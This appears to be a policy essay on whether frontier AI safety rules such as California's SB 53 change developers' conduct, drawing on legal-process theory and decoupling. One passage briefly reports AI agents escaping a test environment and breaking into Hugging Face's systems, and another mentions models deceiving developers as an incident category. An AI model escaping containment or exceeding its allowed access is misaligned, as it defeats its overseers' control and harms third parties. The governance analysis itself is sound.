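# Measuring whether AI governance rules change what developers do

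## The rules on frontier AI developers and what it means to follow them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Since 2023 they have made public pledges about safety, and governments have added binding rules through the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Nearly all of these pledges and rules rely on safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and what safeguards each finding triggers. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine include a duty to have such a framework.

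Anyone judging these rules needs to know whether the people concerned accept them as a rightful basis for decisions, which legal theorists call authority, and whether the rules make developers act differently than they otherwise would. A developer can comply with much of the text without changing its behaviour.

### What the rules require

The first rules for frontier AI developers were pledges. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and to protect their model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Eight more companies joined that September. Researchers have since scored how far the companies' disclosures show that they kept these promises.

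In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced more pledges at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the first 16 signatories: all seven companies from the July 2023 list, IBM and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The number eventually reached 20, according to CSIS. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Neither the White House pledges nor the Seoul commitments include a penalty for breaking them.

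California turned much the same promise into a legal duty. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model assisting with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

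Large developers also have reporting duties beyond the framework. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the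 revenue threshold for the heavier duties.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's thresholds and most of its definitions, but they shorten the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois also restored the audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a yearly check by an independent third party on whether a large developer complies, with rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. In California, Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditing in September 2026. According to Xinhua's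 *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), they set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and create a register of auditors by January 2029. SB 53 still does not require a developer to hire an auditor.

The EU AI Act covers smaller models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed steps, including a written safety framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. CSIS notes that the EU rules also cover harms the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and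 violations of rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) points out that much of what developers disclose under the EU rules goes to the regulator, whereas the California law makes it public.

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. The state entries are based on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine, and the EU entries are based on the timetable and penalties in the Act.

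| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
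| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025; powers to fine since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Open to signature | None of its own; the AI Office enforces the Act | None of its own |
| White House (2023) and Seoul (2024) pledges | Voluntary | None | None |

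SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws that binds anyone yet, and its future is uncertain. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in late September 2026 to endorse self-regulation by the industry. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by early October companies had begun working to adopt the safety framework Trump had laid out.

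### Document, duty, conduct and risk

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that, before releasing a model, it will test whether the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If the model can, the developer promises to add filters that outside experts have tried and failed to break. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the framework and follow it. Someone who then reports that the company "complies" may mean any of four things.

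They may mean that the document exists. Anyone can check online that it does and that it mentions all ten topics the statute lists. But the statute requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a framework that contains the pathogen promise and one that refers to "appropriate testing" could both pass.

Saying that a developer follows the rules may mean that it has met its legal duty. SB 53 requires a developer not only to publish a framework but also to implement it and comply with it. If the framework promises a pathogen test before release and filters at launch, checking compliance requires knowing whether staff ran the test on time, what the result was, and whether the filters were in place when customers arrived. Most of that information is in internal records. The duty also changes when the framework does. A developer that expects to miss its own promise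 can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the new version.

A developer can meet the duty in full without the law having changed its conduct. If it has run the same pathogen test on every model since 2024 and would have kept running it anyway, SB 53 has had no effect on that test. This is plausible because, according to the statute's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. To measure the law's effect, a researcher has to compare the developer's conduct with what it would have done without the law, which may differ from what it did the year before. For example, a developer under commercial pressure might have dropped the test in 2026 without the law. Its conduct would then look unchanged from one year to the next, even though the law was the reason it kept running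 the test.

Finally, they may mean that the public is safer. Better conduct does not guarantee this, because the test may miss what the model can do, or the danger may arise somewhere the promise does not cover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that one of the models was unreleased and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters for the test. Keeping a promise about what happens before release, even perfectly, would not have prevented the incident.

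The first two of these claims concern formal compliance, which means doing what the text of a rule requires, whether or not this changes the conduct the rule targets. Behavioural effectiveness is the difference between what developers do under a rule and what they would have done without it. Evidence of compliance is often presented as evidence of effectiveness, mostly because documents are much easier to collect.

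### Why the gap matters more here than in older fields

SB 53 lets developers write the standards they must follow, whereas a public agency sets a coal-fired power station's emission limit and an inspector can measure what leaves the chimney. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill prescribes no particular standards and asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The penalties give developers a reason to write loosely, because each exact promise is one more thing the Attorney General could prove they broke. The reports on internal use have a similar weakness, since developers must summarise "any assessment" and one that assesses little has little to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments, without setting a minimum for the assessments themselves, rewards companies for skipping them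 or doing them badly. SB 53 narrows this loophole by requiring developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess internal use, but they still decide how thorough to be.

The company also holds most of the evidence. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the summaries and incident reports it sends to the state are exempt from California's public records law. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, even the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. A prosecutor can demand evidence that the documents leave out, but only one case at a time. The state served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and, as the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not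 the Wild West* (2026) announced, sued the company in November.

The small number of companies also makes a rule's effect hard to measure. KPMG judges that only a few currently meet the revenue and computing thresholds, and a generous count of frontier developers worldwide is perhaps ten. Research on compliance in older fields can compare thousands of factories or clinics. Suppose that eight of ten developers under a rule run a certain test, and six of ten developers outside it do. If the rule made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in the same direction, about three times in ten. With a thousand firms in each group and the same proportions, chance would almost never produce such a gap. In practice, there is no group of ten developers outside the rule to compare against, because the same few companies sell their models in California and in Europe.

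### Intentions, or evidence for later rules

Critics of SB 53 have focused on its lack of a standard. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores the statute on a four-level scale against ten principles for governing AI. It rates two principles as absent, five as vague and three as partly met. It concludes that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, but SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

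That criticism is partly too harsh, because the law requires more than statements of intent. A transparency report must include the results of risk assessments, and a developer that breaks its own framework is liable for a penalty. Some of the low marks also concern matters the legislature was not trying to regulate, such as intellectual property in training data. The objection about verification still holds, since no outsider has to confirm that a result is correct or that the developer kept a promise. Developers can also comply with the law while promising very little.

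Defenders reply that this was intended. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks to inform later laws. Companies design the safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

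If the reply is right, SB 53 could be worth having even if no developer has yet changed its conduct, because the law would work by informing legislators. But legislators learn something only if the documents are accurate and informative, so the reply depends on the verification that the critics find missing. Ziosi and her co-authors accept part of this. They call the law a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

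Incident reports may provide little evidence. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A state official told the August hearing that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the incidents will be anonymised and combined, so readers will not be able to compare an incident with the framework of the company that had it.

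## Defining authority and control: what legal-process theories say a working rule is

Whether SB 53 is a working rule depends on the definition, and legal theorists disagree about that. Legal-process theorists look for law in how people make decisions under rules, carry those decisions out, and accept or resist the result. They treat the text of a statute as one piece of evidence among several.

These theorists had courts, legislatures and states in mind and did not apply their ideas to AI developers. A reader may therefore accept the definitions but dispute the examples about SB 53 and the voluntary pledges.

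### Decisions that people accept and carry out

The New Haven School is named after the home of Yale Law School, where the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the international lawyer Myres McDougal began to work together in the 1930s. They objected to the common definition of law as a body of rules, partly because it hides an ambiguity. In *Law as a Process of Decision*, a lecture to Yale's entering class of 1955, McDougal explained that someone who says "this is the law" may be summarising what authorities have said, predicting what they will say, or stating a preference. One of his examples was a 1938 case in which the owner of a Pittsburgh baseball team sued a radio station for broadcasting reports from observers it had posted outside the ground, where they could see over the fence. The court stopped the broadcasts because they violated the owner's property rights. An Australian court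 had reached the opposite result on similar facts, so a teacher could fairly ask whether the property rights were the reason for the decision or a result of it.

"Frontier developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities" is ambiguous in the same way. A speaker may be reporting what the frameworks promise, predicting what staff will do before the next release, or saying what they ought to do.

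*Criteria for a Theory About Law* (Lasswell and McDougal, 1971) defines law as decisions that have both authority and control. A decision has authority when the community thinks the right people made it, by the right procedure and on the right criteria. Lasswell and McDougal meant this as an empirical matter, since a researcher can find out how common such views are in the community. A decision has control when the choice is "realized in significant degree in practice".

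Lasswell and McDougal also distinguished perspectives from operations. Perspectives are what people demand, whom they identify with and what they expect when they make a choice. Operations are the choices they make and enforce by threatening severe losses or promising large benefits. At an AI developer, interviews and internal memos would mostly give evidence of perspectives, while test logs, release dates and the filters running on launch day would give evidence of operations. Lasswell and McDougal warned that a study of rules alone may have no bearing on what is happening in a community, and that a study of power alone misses why people accept some decisions and fight others.

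They also argued for looking past the text because legislators commonly write rules in opposing pairs. Each side in a dispute wants its interest included, and the public learns which interest prevails only from a series of particular decisions. SB 53 fits this description well. It requires publication but allows redaction, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance but excuses reasonable ones made in good faith. Readers therefore can't tell from the text how much a developer will disclose.

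On this theory, SB 53 would be working if two things were observed together. The people concerned, including those who dislike the law, would say that the legislature was entitled to make it and that the Attorney General is entitled to enforce it. They would also act on decisions made under the law, so that a developer whose framework required holding a model back until it was tested would do so.

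Control in this sense is weaker than behavioural effectiveness because it involves no comparison with what would have happened without the rule. For example, a model may wait for its test because a data centre was late rather than because of the rule. Lasswell and McDougal were aware of this problem. They treated control as the product of many interacting variables, which researchers would have to untangle after finding that a decision was carried out.

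### The four combinations

A decision may have authority, control, both or neither. The examples in the last column of the table are hypothetical.

| Authority | Control | New Haven name | Example involving an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Law | A court fines a developer for skipping a promised test. The developer accepts that the court may do so, pays, and tests its next model. |
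| No | Yes | Naked power | A chip supplier makes a developer drop a safeguard by threatening to cancel its orders. |
| Yes | No | Pretense (1971) or illusion (1956) | Everyone agrees that the state may require frameworks. Developers publish them and their staff ignore them. |
| No | No | None given | An outside group drafts a testing standard that no public body adopts and no developer follows. |

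Most rules will fall somewhere between these extremes. Lasswell and McDougal declined to set a ratio of authority to control above which a rule becomes law. They thought it more useful to find out what the ratio is in a particular setting, how it has changed and how someone might change it. A researcher can then compare a rule that nearly everyone accepts but officials enforce in only one case out of ten with other rules, without deciding whether it counts as law.

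Law and pretence look the same on paper, because in both the legislature has passed a statute and the company has published a document. Organisational sociologists call a gap between policy and practice decoupling. Wiessner's *Law as a Means to a Public Order of Human Dignity* recounts how W. Michael Reisman, who joined Lasswell and McDougal in the early 1960s, distinguished a group's "myth", which is the law as it officially appears, from its "operational code", which is how its members really behave. Reisman applied the distinction to bribery in his book *Folded Lies*. Suppose that a framework gives a safety team the power to stop a release, but everyone in the company knows that the launch date always takes priority. The framework is then the myth, and putting the launch date first is the operational code. An outsider who reads only the framework will be wrong about how the company decides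 on releases.

### Reisman's three messages

The table sorts rules that already have a track record. Reisman (1981), in *International Lawmaking*, offered a way to examine a rule while it is being made. He treated lawmaking as communication, in which the lawmaker must convey three messages to the people the rule addresses. The policy content is the conduct the lawmaker wants from them. The authority signal is that the lawmaker has the right to ask for it. The control intention is that the lawmaker intends to make the rule effective and has the means to do so. Wiessner describes the backing for the rule as either a threat of severe loss or a strong expectation of benefit.

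According to Venzke (2016), in *Contemporary Theories and International Lawmaking*, Reisman held that international law emerges from a mass of communications among many kinds of actors, not only governments. He rejected as a myth the practice of finding international law by consulting the official list of sources in the Statute of the International Court of Justice.

The contribution of each message is clear from what happens when it is missing. Without policy content, people know who is in charge and that punishment may follow, but not what to do. A duty to be "responsible" with powerful models, backed by a large fine, would have this problem. Without the authority signal, people receive a clear demand and a credible threat, as they would from a blackmailer. Without the control intention, people hear a legitimate body describe good conduct and infer that ignoring it has no consequences.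 Such a text can still influence them, as advice does.

In Reisman's account, a rule lapses if its audience stops receiving any one of these messages, even if the text stays in the statute book. For example, a prosecutor who never opens a case gradually withdraws the control message.

Control intention is something an audience perceives, and an observer can look for it on the day a law is signed. Control itself depends on what happens later. For example, a government may convince every developer that it intends to enforce a rule and then turn out to lack the engineers to do it.

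### The messages in a pledge and in a statute

The Seoul commitments and SB 53 make a good test, because they ask for much the same thing.

Some of the policy content of the Seoul commitments is specific, since anyone could check on the due date whether a company had published its framework. The more important promise, to hold back models whose risks are too high, is much vaguer. Each company sets its own thresholds, so a reader can't tell from the commitments alone which models they would stop.

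The authority signal is mixed. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, which gave the commitments some standing, but neither government claimed a right to decide whether a company had kept its word. Each company bound itself by signing. Colleagues, customers and journalists may well think a company ought to do what it publicly promised, and to that extent the pledge has authority. But they probably would not think either government could order a signatory to withdraw a model because of the pledge.

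The commitments carry almost no control message because they name no penalty. They may carry a little if benefits count, since a company might expect to gain a good reputation by keeping the pledge, or hope that visible self-restraint will delay stricter laws. These expectations can affect conduct only if somebody notices whether companies keep their promises. On Reisman's scheme, then, the commitments gave one clear instruction about a document and a vaguer one about conduct, but attached few consequences to either.

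SB 53 strengthens two of the messages considerably because a legislature enacted it, a governor signed it, and the Attorney General can seek penalties. The state's subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI showed other developers that California is willing to act against a large AI company. The federal government has been sending a contrary signal through the president's task force on state AI laws, which gave developers reason to doubt both California's right to regulate them and how long its power to do so will last.

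The policy content improved less. The developer decides what compliance involves, so the three messages need to be checked in both the statute and the framework. If the developer commits to a pathogen test in its framework, SB 53 sends all three messages, because the statute's authority and penalty apply to a definite act. If the developer commits only to "appropriate testing", the same authority and penalty apply, but there is hardly anything to enforce.

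An evaluator can observe most of this by asking the people who run tests and approve releases at several developers what the rule requires of them next month, who is entitled to require it, and what they think would happen if they did not do it. If their answers to the first question have little in common, the rule's content has not reached them, even if the drafters thought it was clear.

### Why accept a decision one thinks is wrong

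The New Haven definition bases authority on what people believe, but leaves open whether they have good reason to believe it. Henry M. Hart and Albert Sacks of Harvard Law School supplied a reason in *The Legal Process*, a set of teaching materials that law schools used in a tentative edition from 1958. Lasswell and McDougal credited Hart and Sacks with the idea of law as a process of decision, but thought they had not connected it enough with the society around it.

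Hart and Sacks begin with the fact that people who live together depend on one another and want different things. Debate will not always resolve their disagreements about which policy is best, so they need procedures for settling them, and a settlement is of little use if the losers treat it as optional. Hart and Sacks's principle of institutional settlement therefore holds that when a properly established procedure has been properly followed, everyone ought to accept the resulting decision as binding until it is properly changed.

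The principle suits AI governance because experts disagree so much about the risks. Nobody can show that SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue are correct. A developer may think both silly and still have a reason to follow the law, since the alternative is for each company to choose its own thresholds. That reason holds only if the procedure was proper and remains open to those who lost. SB 53 does fairly well on the first condition, since its opponents won real concessions before it passed.

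The key evidence under Hart and Sacks's principle of institutional settlement is how the losers behave after a decision. Suppose a developer lobbied against audits in Illinois and lost. It would be treating the matter as settled if it hired a competent auditor while asking the legislature to repeal the duty, but not if it hired the most pliable auditor it could find. Suing to overturn a state law is consistent with the principle, because courts are an established way to decide who may regulate what. Quietly ignoring the law until the court rules is much harder to reconcile with it.

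### Acting in line with a rule and acting because of it

A company may follow a rule without accepting it. In *Law as a Means to Human Flourishing*, González Rivera traces the New Haven School's practical view of law to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In 1897, Holmes advised anyone wanting to know the law to look at it from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who wants to predict what the courts will do to him but does not care about right and wrong.

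The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart (not the Hart at Harvard) thought this left out most of what rules do. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he described an observer who knows nothing of traffic rules but could record that cars usually stop when the light turns red, and could predict the next stop quite well. For the drivers, though, red is a reason to stop. They criticise someone who drives through it, think the criticism deserved, and say that he "should have" stopped. People who treat a pattern of conduct as a standard for themselves and others take what Hart called the internal point of view.

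He drew a related contrast between being obliged and having an obligation. A man who hands his wallet to a gunman is obliged to do it, but nobody would say that he has an obligation to.

Hart held that a legal system exists if citizens generally obey its rules, from whatever motive, and officials accept its basic rules as common standards for their own work. Not everyone has to take the internal point of view. People may also accept a rule for non-moral reasons, such as long-term self-interest, habit, or the wish to do as others do. By this account, SB 53 can be valid law in California even if every developer obeys it only from fear.

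Fear of penalties would do little to make companies comply, though. Suppose that skipping a promised test would bring a launch forward by a week and earn the company $5 million. The maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, so if the Attorney General discovers one such violation in ten, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the cost, but a company that reasoned only as Holmes's bad man does would still often skip the test. When companies keep such promises under pressure, they probably have reasons other than the fine.

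To find out whether it is the rule, an observer needs a case where following the rule is burdensome and outsiders are unlikely to learn of a breach. If a manager proposes to skip the pathogen test, does an engineer object by pointing to the framework? Do colleagues regard that objection as proper or naive? When someone does skip a test, do people at the company treat it as a fault or as a clever shortcut? The company's view is only the views of its people, and these may differ between the safety team and those who set launch dates.

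Test records alone cannot show why a developer runs a test. Two developers might run the same test on every model, one because a large customer's contract requires it and the other because its framework does. Their logs would match until the customer left and the first developer stopped testing.

Acting because of a rule, in Hart's sense, also differs from behavioural effectiveness. The second developer's staff may sincerely treat the framework as their reason for testing, even though the same large customer would have insisted on the test anyway. Removing the framework would then change nothing. Conversely, a developer that obeys a rule only to avoid a fine has not taken the internal point of view, but the rule has changed what it does. An evaluator interested in both therefore has to assess them separately.

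### How an outside rule becomes an inside one

Hart described acceptance but said little about how people come to it. Harold Koh, a professor at Yale Law School, tried to explain how states come to it in a theory he called transnational legal process. In *The Continuing Influence of the New Haven School*, Hathaway places Koh among the school's heirs because he stresses that norms guide behaviour and that power does not explain everything.

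Koh's *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) breaks the process into three steps. Someone provokes an interaction, for instance by suing, protesting or opening negotiations. This forces the parties to interpret how the rule applies to their case. The side that started the interaction then tries to get the other side to build this interpretation into its own rules and routines, a step Koh called internalisation. After many rounds, officials follow the rule because it is part of how their organisation works, and departing from it has become awkward and difficult.

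The dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows the sequence. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed tests of space-based missile defences. Senators and former negotiators challenged this reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that only the new reading permitted. In 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the older reading, although no foreign power had forced the United States to do so.

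Koh's *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999) distinguishes four relationships between conduct and a rule. In coincidence, people happen to do what the rule requires. In conformity, they know of the rule and follow it when convenient, but feel little obligation to. In compliance, they accept the rule's influence to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. In obedience, they have internalised the rule. An AI developer that publishes a test result could have any of these four relationships to a rule that requires it. Koh's "compliance" is much narrower than formal compliance, which can have any motive.

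The first two steps have already happened in California. The August hearing was an interaction, and an official interpreted SB 53 there by saying that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. If developers now write this reading into their reporting procedures, they will have internalised the rule in Koh's sense, and staff will have learned that SB 53 does not require them to report an escape from a test environment into another company's systems. Internalisation makes a rule durable, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on which interpretation people absorb.

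Venzke finds a similar difficulty in the theory itself. Koh's followers hold that interaction both creates rules and leads people to internalise them. Venzke thinks both are probably true, but he suspects that people change a norm as they internalise it. He finds the theory strongest on why states comply and much vaguer on how law is made, and he sees no clear argument for Koh's claim that wide participation makes the outcome legitimate. Evaluators should therefore record what a rule meant at the start. Otherwise a company could appear to be complying more closely when the rule's meaning has narrowed to match what the company does.

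Most signs that a developer has internalised a rule, in Koh's sense, are routine. Release checklists mention it, someone's job includes it, new staff learn it in training, and the budget has a line for it. Continued compliance after outside pressure falls is better evidence. If a federal law displaced SB 53 and developers kept sending incident reports to an office that could no longer demand them, internalisation would be a plausible explanation. But a company that had always meant to report would do the same, so an evaluator also needs to know what the company did before the law.

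### Does the theory reduce law to power?

Critics have long complained that the New Haven School leaves nothing distinctive about law. Venzke reports a version of this complaint from systems theorists, who follow the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They argue that speaking the language of law commits people to certain kinds of argument, and that explaining legal practice entirely by power and values turns it into "politics by other means". Critics can point to Reisman's method, which can grant legal status to humanitarian concerns even when they conflict with norms from the formal sources of law. An evaluator who reasoned this way might conclude that SB 53 requires outside audits because the public wants them, even though the legislature removed the audit requirement.

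Critics also charged that the school served the United States in the Cold War. Wiessner rejects this as a caricature, citing, among other things, Reisman's work on racial discrimination and indigenous peoples, but he concedes that McDougal and Reisman took controversial positions on American uses of force and that early adherents fell out over Vietnam. Two historical studies suggest that the school was closer to the mainstream than its image as an eccentric sect implies. *The New Haven School*, an intellectual history, argues that its style of argument was representative of mid-century American international law. *Yale's Policy Science and International Law* (2016) argues that mainstream lawyers objected to the school's rigid concepts and formulas, not to thinking about policy.

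Hathaway answers the main objection by pointing out that Lasswell and McDougal were arguing against political realists such as Hans Morgenthau. After the Second World War, these realists held that states simply pursue power and that much of international law was hardly law because states did not comply with it. Lasswell and McDougal agreed that understanding state behaviour requires understanding power, but insisted that authority matters too. Their definitions reflect this by distinguishing law from naked power, which they would have had no reason to do if power were enough.

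The New Haven School's definition of authority also limits what an evaluator can read into a rule. Wiessner notes that when Reisman sits as an arbitrator, he uses traditional legal argument because the parties expect a decision under the rules they agreed to. People in California likewise expect a court to apply the statute the legislature passed. A judge who imposed audits that the statute does not require would be deciding in a way the community does not think right, so the decision would lack authority under this definition.

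The objection is stronger against the school's declared goal, a world order of human dignity, which readers may define very differently. The two definitions can be used without that goal. Lasswell and McDougal would have disliked the separation, since they thought no observer of law is neutral and asked scholars to state their values openly. An evaluator can easily follow that advice. Someone paid by a developers' trade association and someone paid by a safety charity will probably disagree about which conduct matters, so readers should know who made that choice.

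### Whose expectations?

The New Haven definition depends heavily on two loose terms, "community" and "expectation." The community concerned with SB 53 could be the staff of a few companies, the people of California, or everyone whom a catastrophe might harm. Lasswell and McDougal correctly say that communities overlap, from local to global, but this does not help anyone choose among them. They also do not say how common an expectation has to be before it confers authority. Venzke raises a related worry, that all theories that find law in communication have to explain whose interpretation counts and why that person's authority is justified.

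"Expectation" can also mean a belief about what should happen or a belief about what will happen. Suppose that 80% of safety staff at frontier developers think a company that skips a promised test should be penalized, but only 10% think it would be. A single question about whether they "expect" a penalty would mix up these beliefs and hide that most staff support the rule but few think it would be enforced.

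Researchers can fix most of these problems by deciding, before they collect data, whom to ask, whether to ask what will happen or what ought to happen, and what share of answers counts as acceptance. They can then use surveys to measure that share. Readers may still dispute the researchers' choices, but they can see them and try others. No definition can make the groups agree. If developers' staff accept a rule that the public regards as a sham, researchers should report that the rule has authority among the staff but not among the public.

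### Companies that write their own rules

The New Haven writers were interested in private groups as well as courts and treaties, so their theories can be applied to a document that a company wrote for itself. McDougal counted business associations among the bodies through which people exert influence, and Lasswell and McDougal wanted systematic study of private groups. Reisman went further and wrote a book about the law of brief encounters, which, as Wiessner describes it, finds rules in the way strangers stare at one another or stand in line.

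H.L.A. Hart thought a promise was in many ways a better model of law than an order backed by threats, because someone who makes a promise creates an obligation for himself. The same person can be both the author and the subject of a rule.

Hart and Sacks paid close attention to rules that private parties make. Their book opens with a dispute over a carload of spoiled cantaloupes, in which a buyer and a seller had written their own contract using a trade term that the US Department of Agriculture had defined. SB 53 is similar in that the developer chooses the terms and the state enforces them. But a developer can change its framework alone, whereas the cantaloupe seller needed the buyer's agreement to change the contract.

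Castleberry's *The Moral Imperative to Change Unjust Laws and the New Haven School* lists the seven jobs that the School finds in any decision process: gathering information, promoting proposals, prescribing general norms, invoking a norm in a particular case, applying it, terminating it, and appraising performance against goals. Under SB 53, the legislature prescribes that a developer must have a framework, but the developer prescribes its contents. The developer also gathers most of the information, is the first to apply the framework to each model, and can terminate a promise by replacing it. The Attorney General can invoke the framework, and a court can then apply it, but only the version in force at the time. From 2028, Illinois will give part of the appraisal to outside auditors.

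The theories therefore fit a company's own framework, but how well they fit depends on whether anyone other than its managers has a say in the later steps. González Rivera quotes Reisman on the distinction between people who must obey, for whom law is a set of commands, and people who must decide, for whom rules convey community policies to be weighed. A developer under SB 53 is in both positions. When a promised test threatens a launch, its managers can obey the framework or decide to rewrite it, and both may be lawful. Evidence that the framework binds them has to come from what makes rewriting it difficult, such as engineers who would object, customers who would leave, or an Attorney General who would ask why the developer dropped the promise just before releasing the model.

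## Recognising compliance in form only

Companies in other fields have often adopted policies that their staff did not follow. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how this happens. In most of their accounts nobody has to lie, which makes the gap between policy and practice harder to spot than fraud.

### How a policy comes apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt many of their departments, procedures and plans because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. A research department makes a company look modern, and accepted accounting procedures help it answer a charge of negligence. These structures bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, even if they do nothing for the work. Theories of the time held that organisations create such structures because they coordinate work well, but researchers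 who looked inside organisations kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody had carried out.

General rules don't always fit particular cases. A school may find that the official curriculum doesn't suit its pupils. It would lose its standing if it dropped the curriculum and teach badly if it followed it closely, so it keeps the curriculum on paper and leaves teachers to manage as best they can. This is what "decoupling" originally meant. Managers sustain it by inspecting little, setting vague goals and counting activities instead of results, as when a hospital records how many patients it treated but not how many it cured. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and they overlook anomalies to save face.

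Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to decouple formal rules from practice mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't as easily judge how well a high-school graduate has been educated. The safety of an AI model is more like the graduate's education, because a developer whose model has caused no catastrophe cannot show that its safeguards were the reason. On this theory, safety frameworks should spread quickly and resemble one another, while practice varies widely between companies. But similar frameworks are weak evidence of decoupling by themselves, since companies would also copy a procedure that worked.

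### How companies come to define the law they follow

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, used American employment law to explain how such a symbol can come to count as obeying the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts, did not clearly define it. Employers needed a way to show that they were complying, so they created grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm until they looked like standard practice for a law-abiding employer. When employees sued, employers pointed to the procedures, and judges began to accept them as evidence that no discrimination had occurred. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

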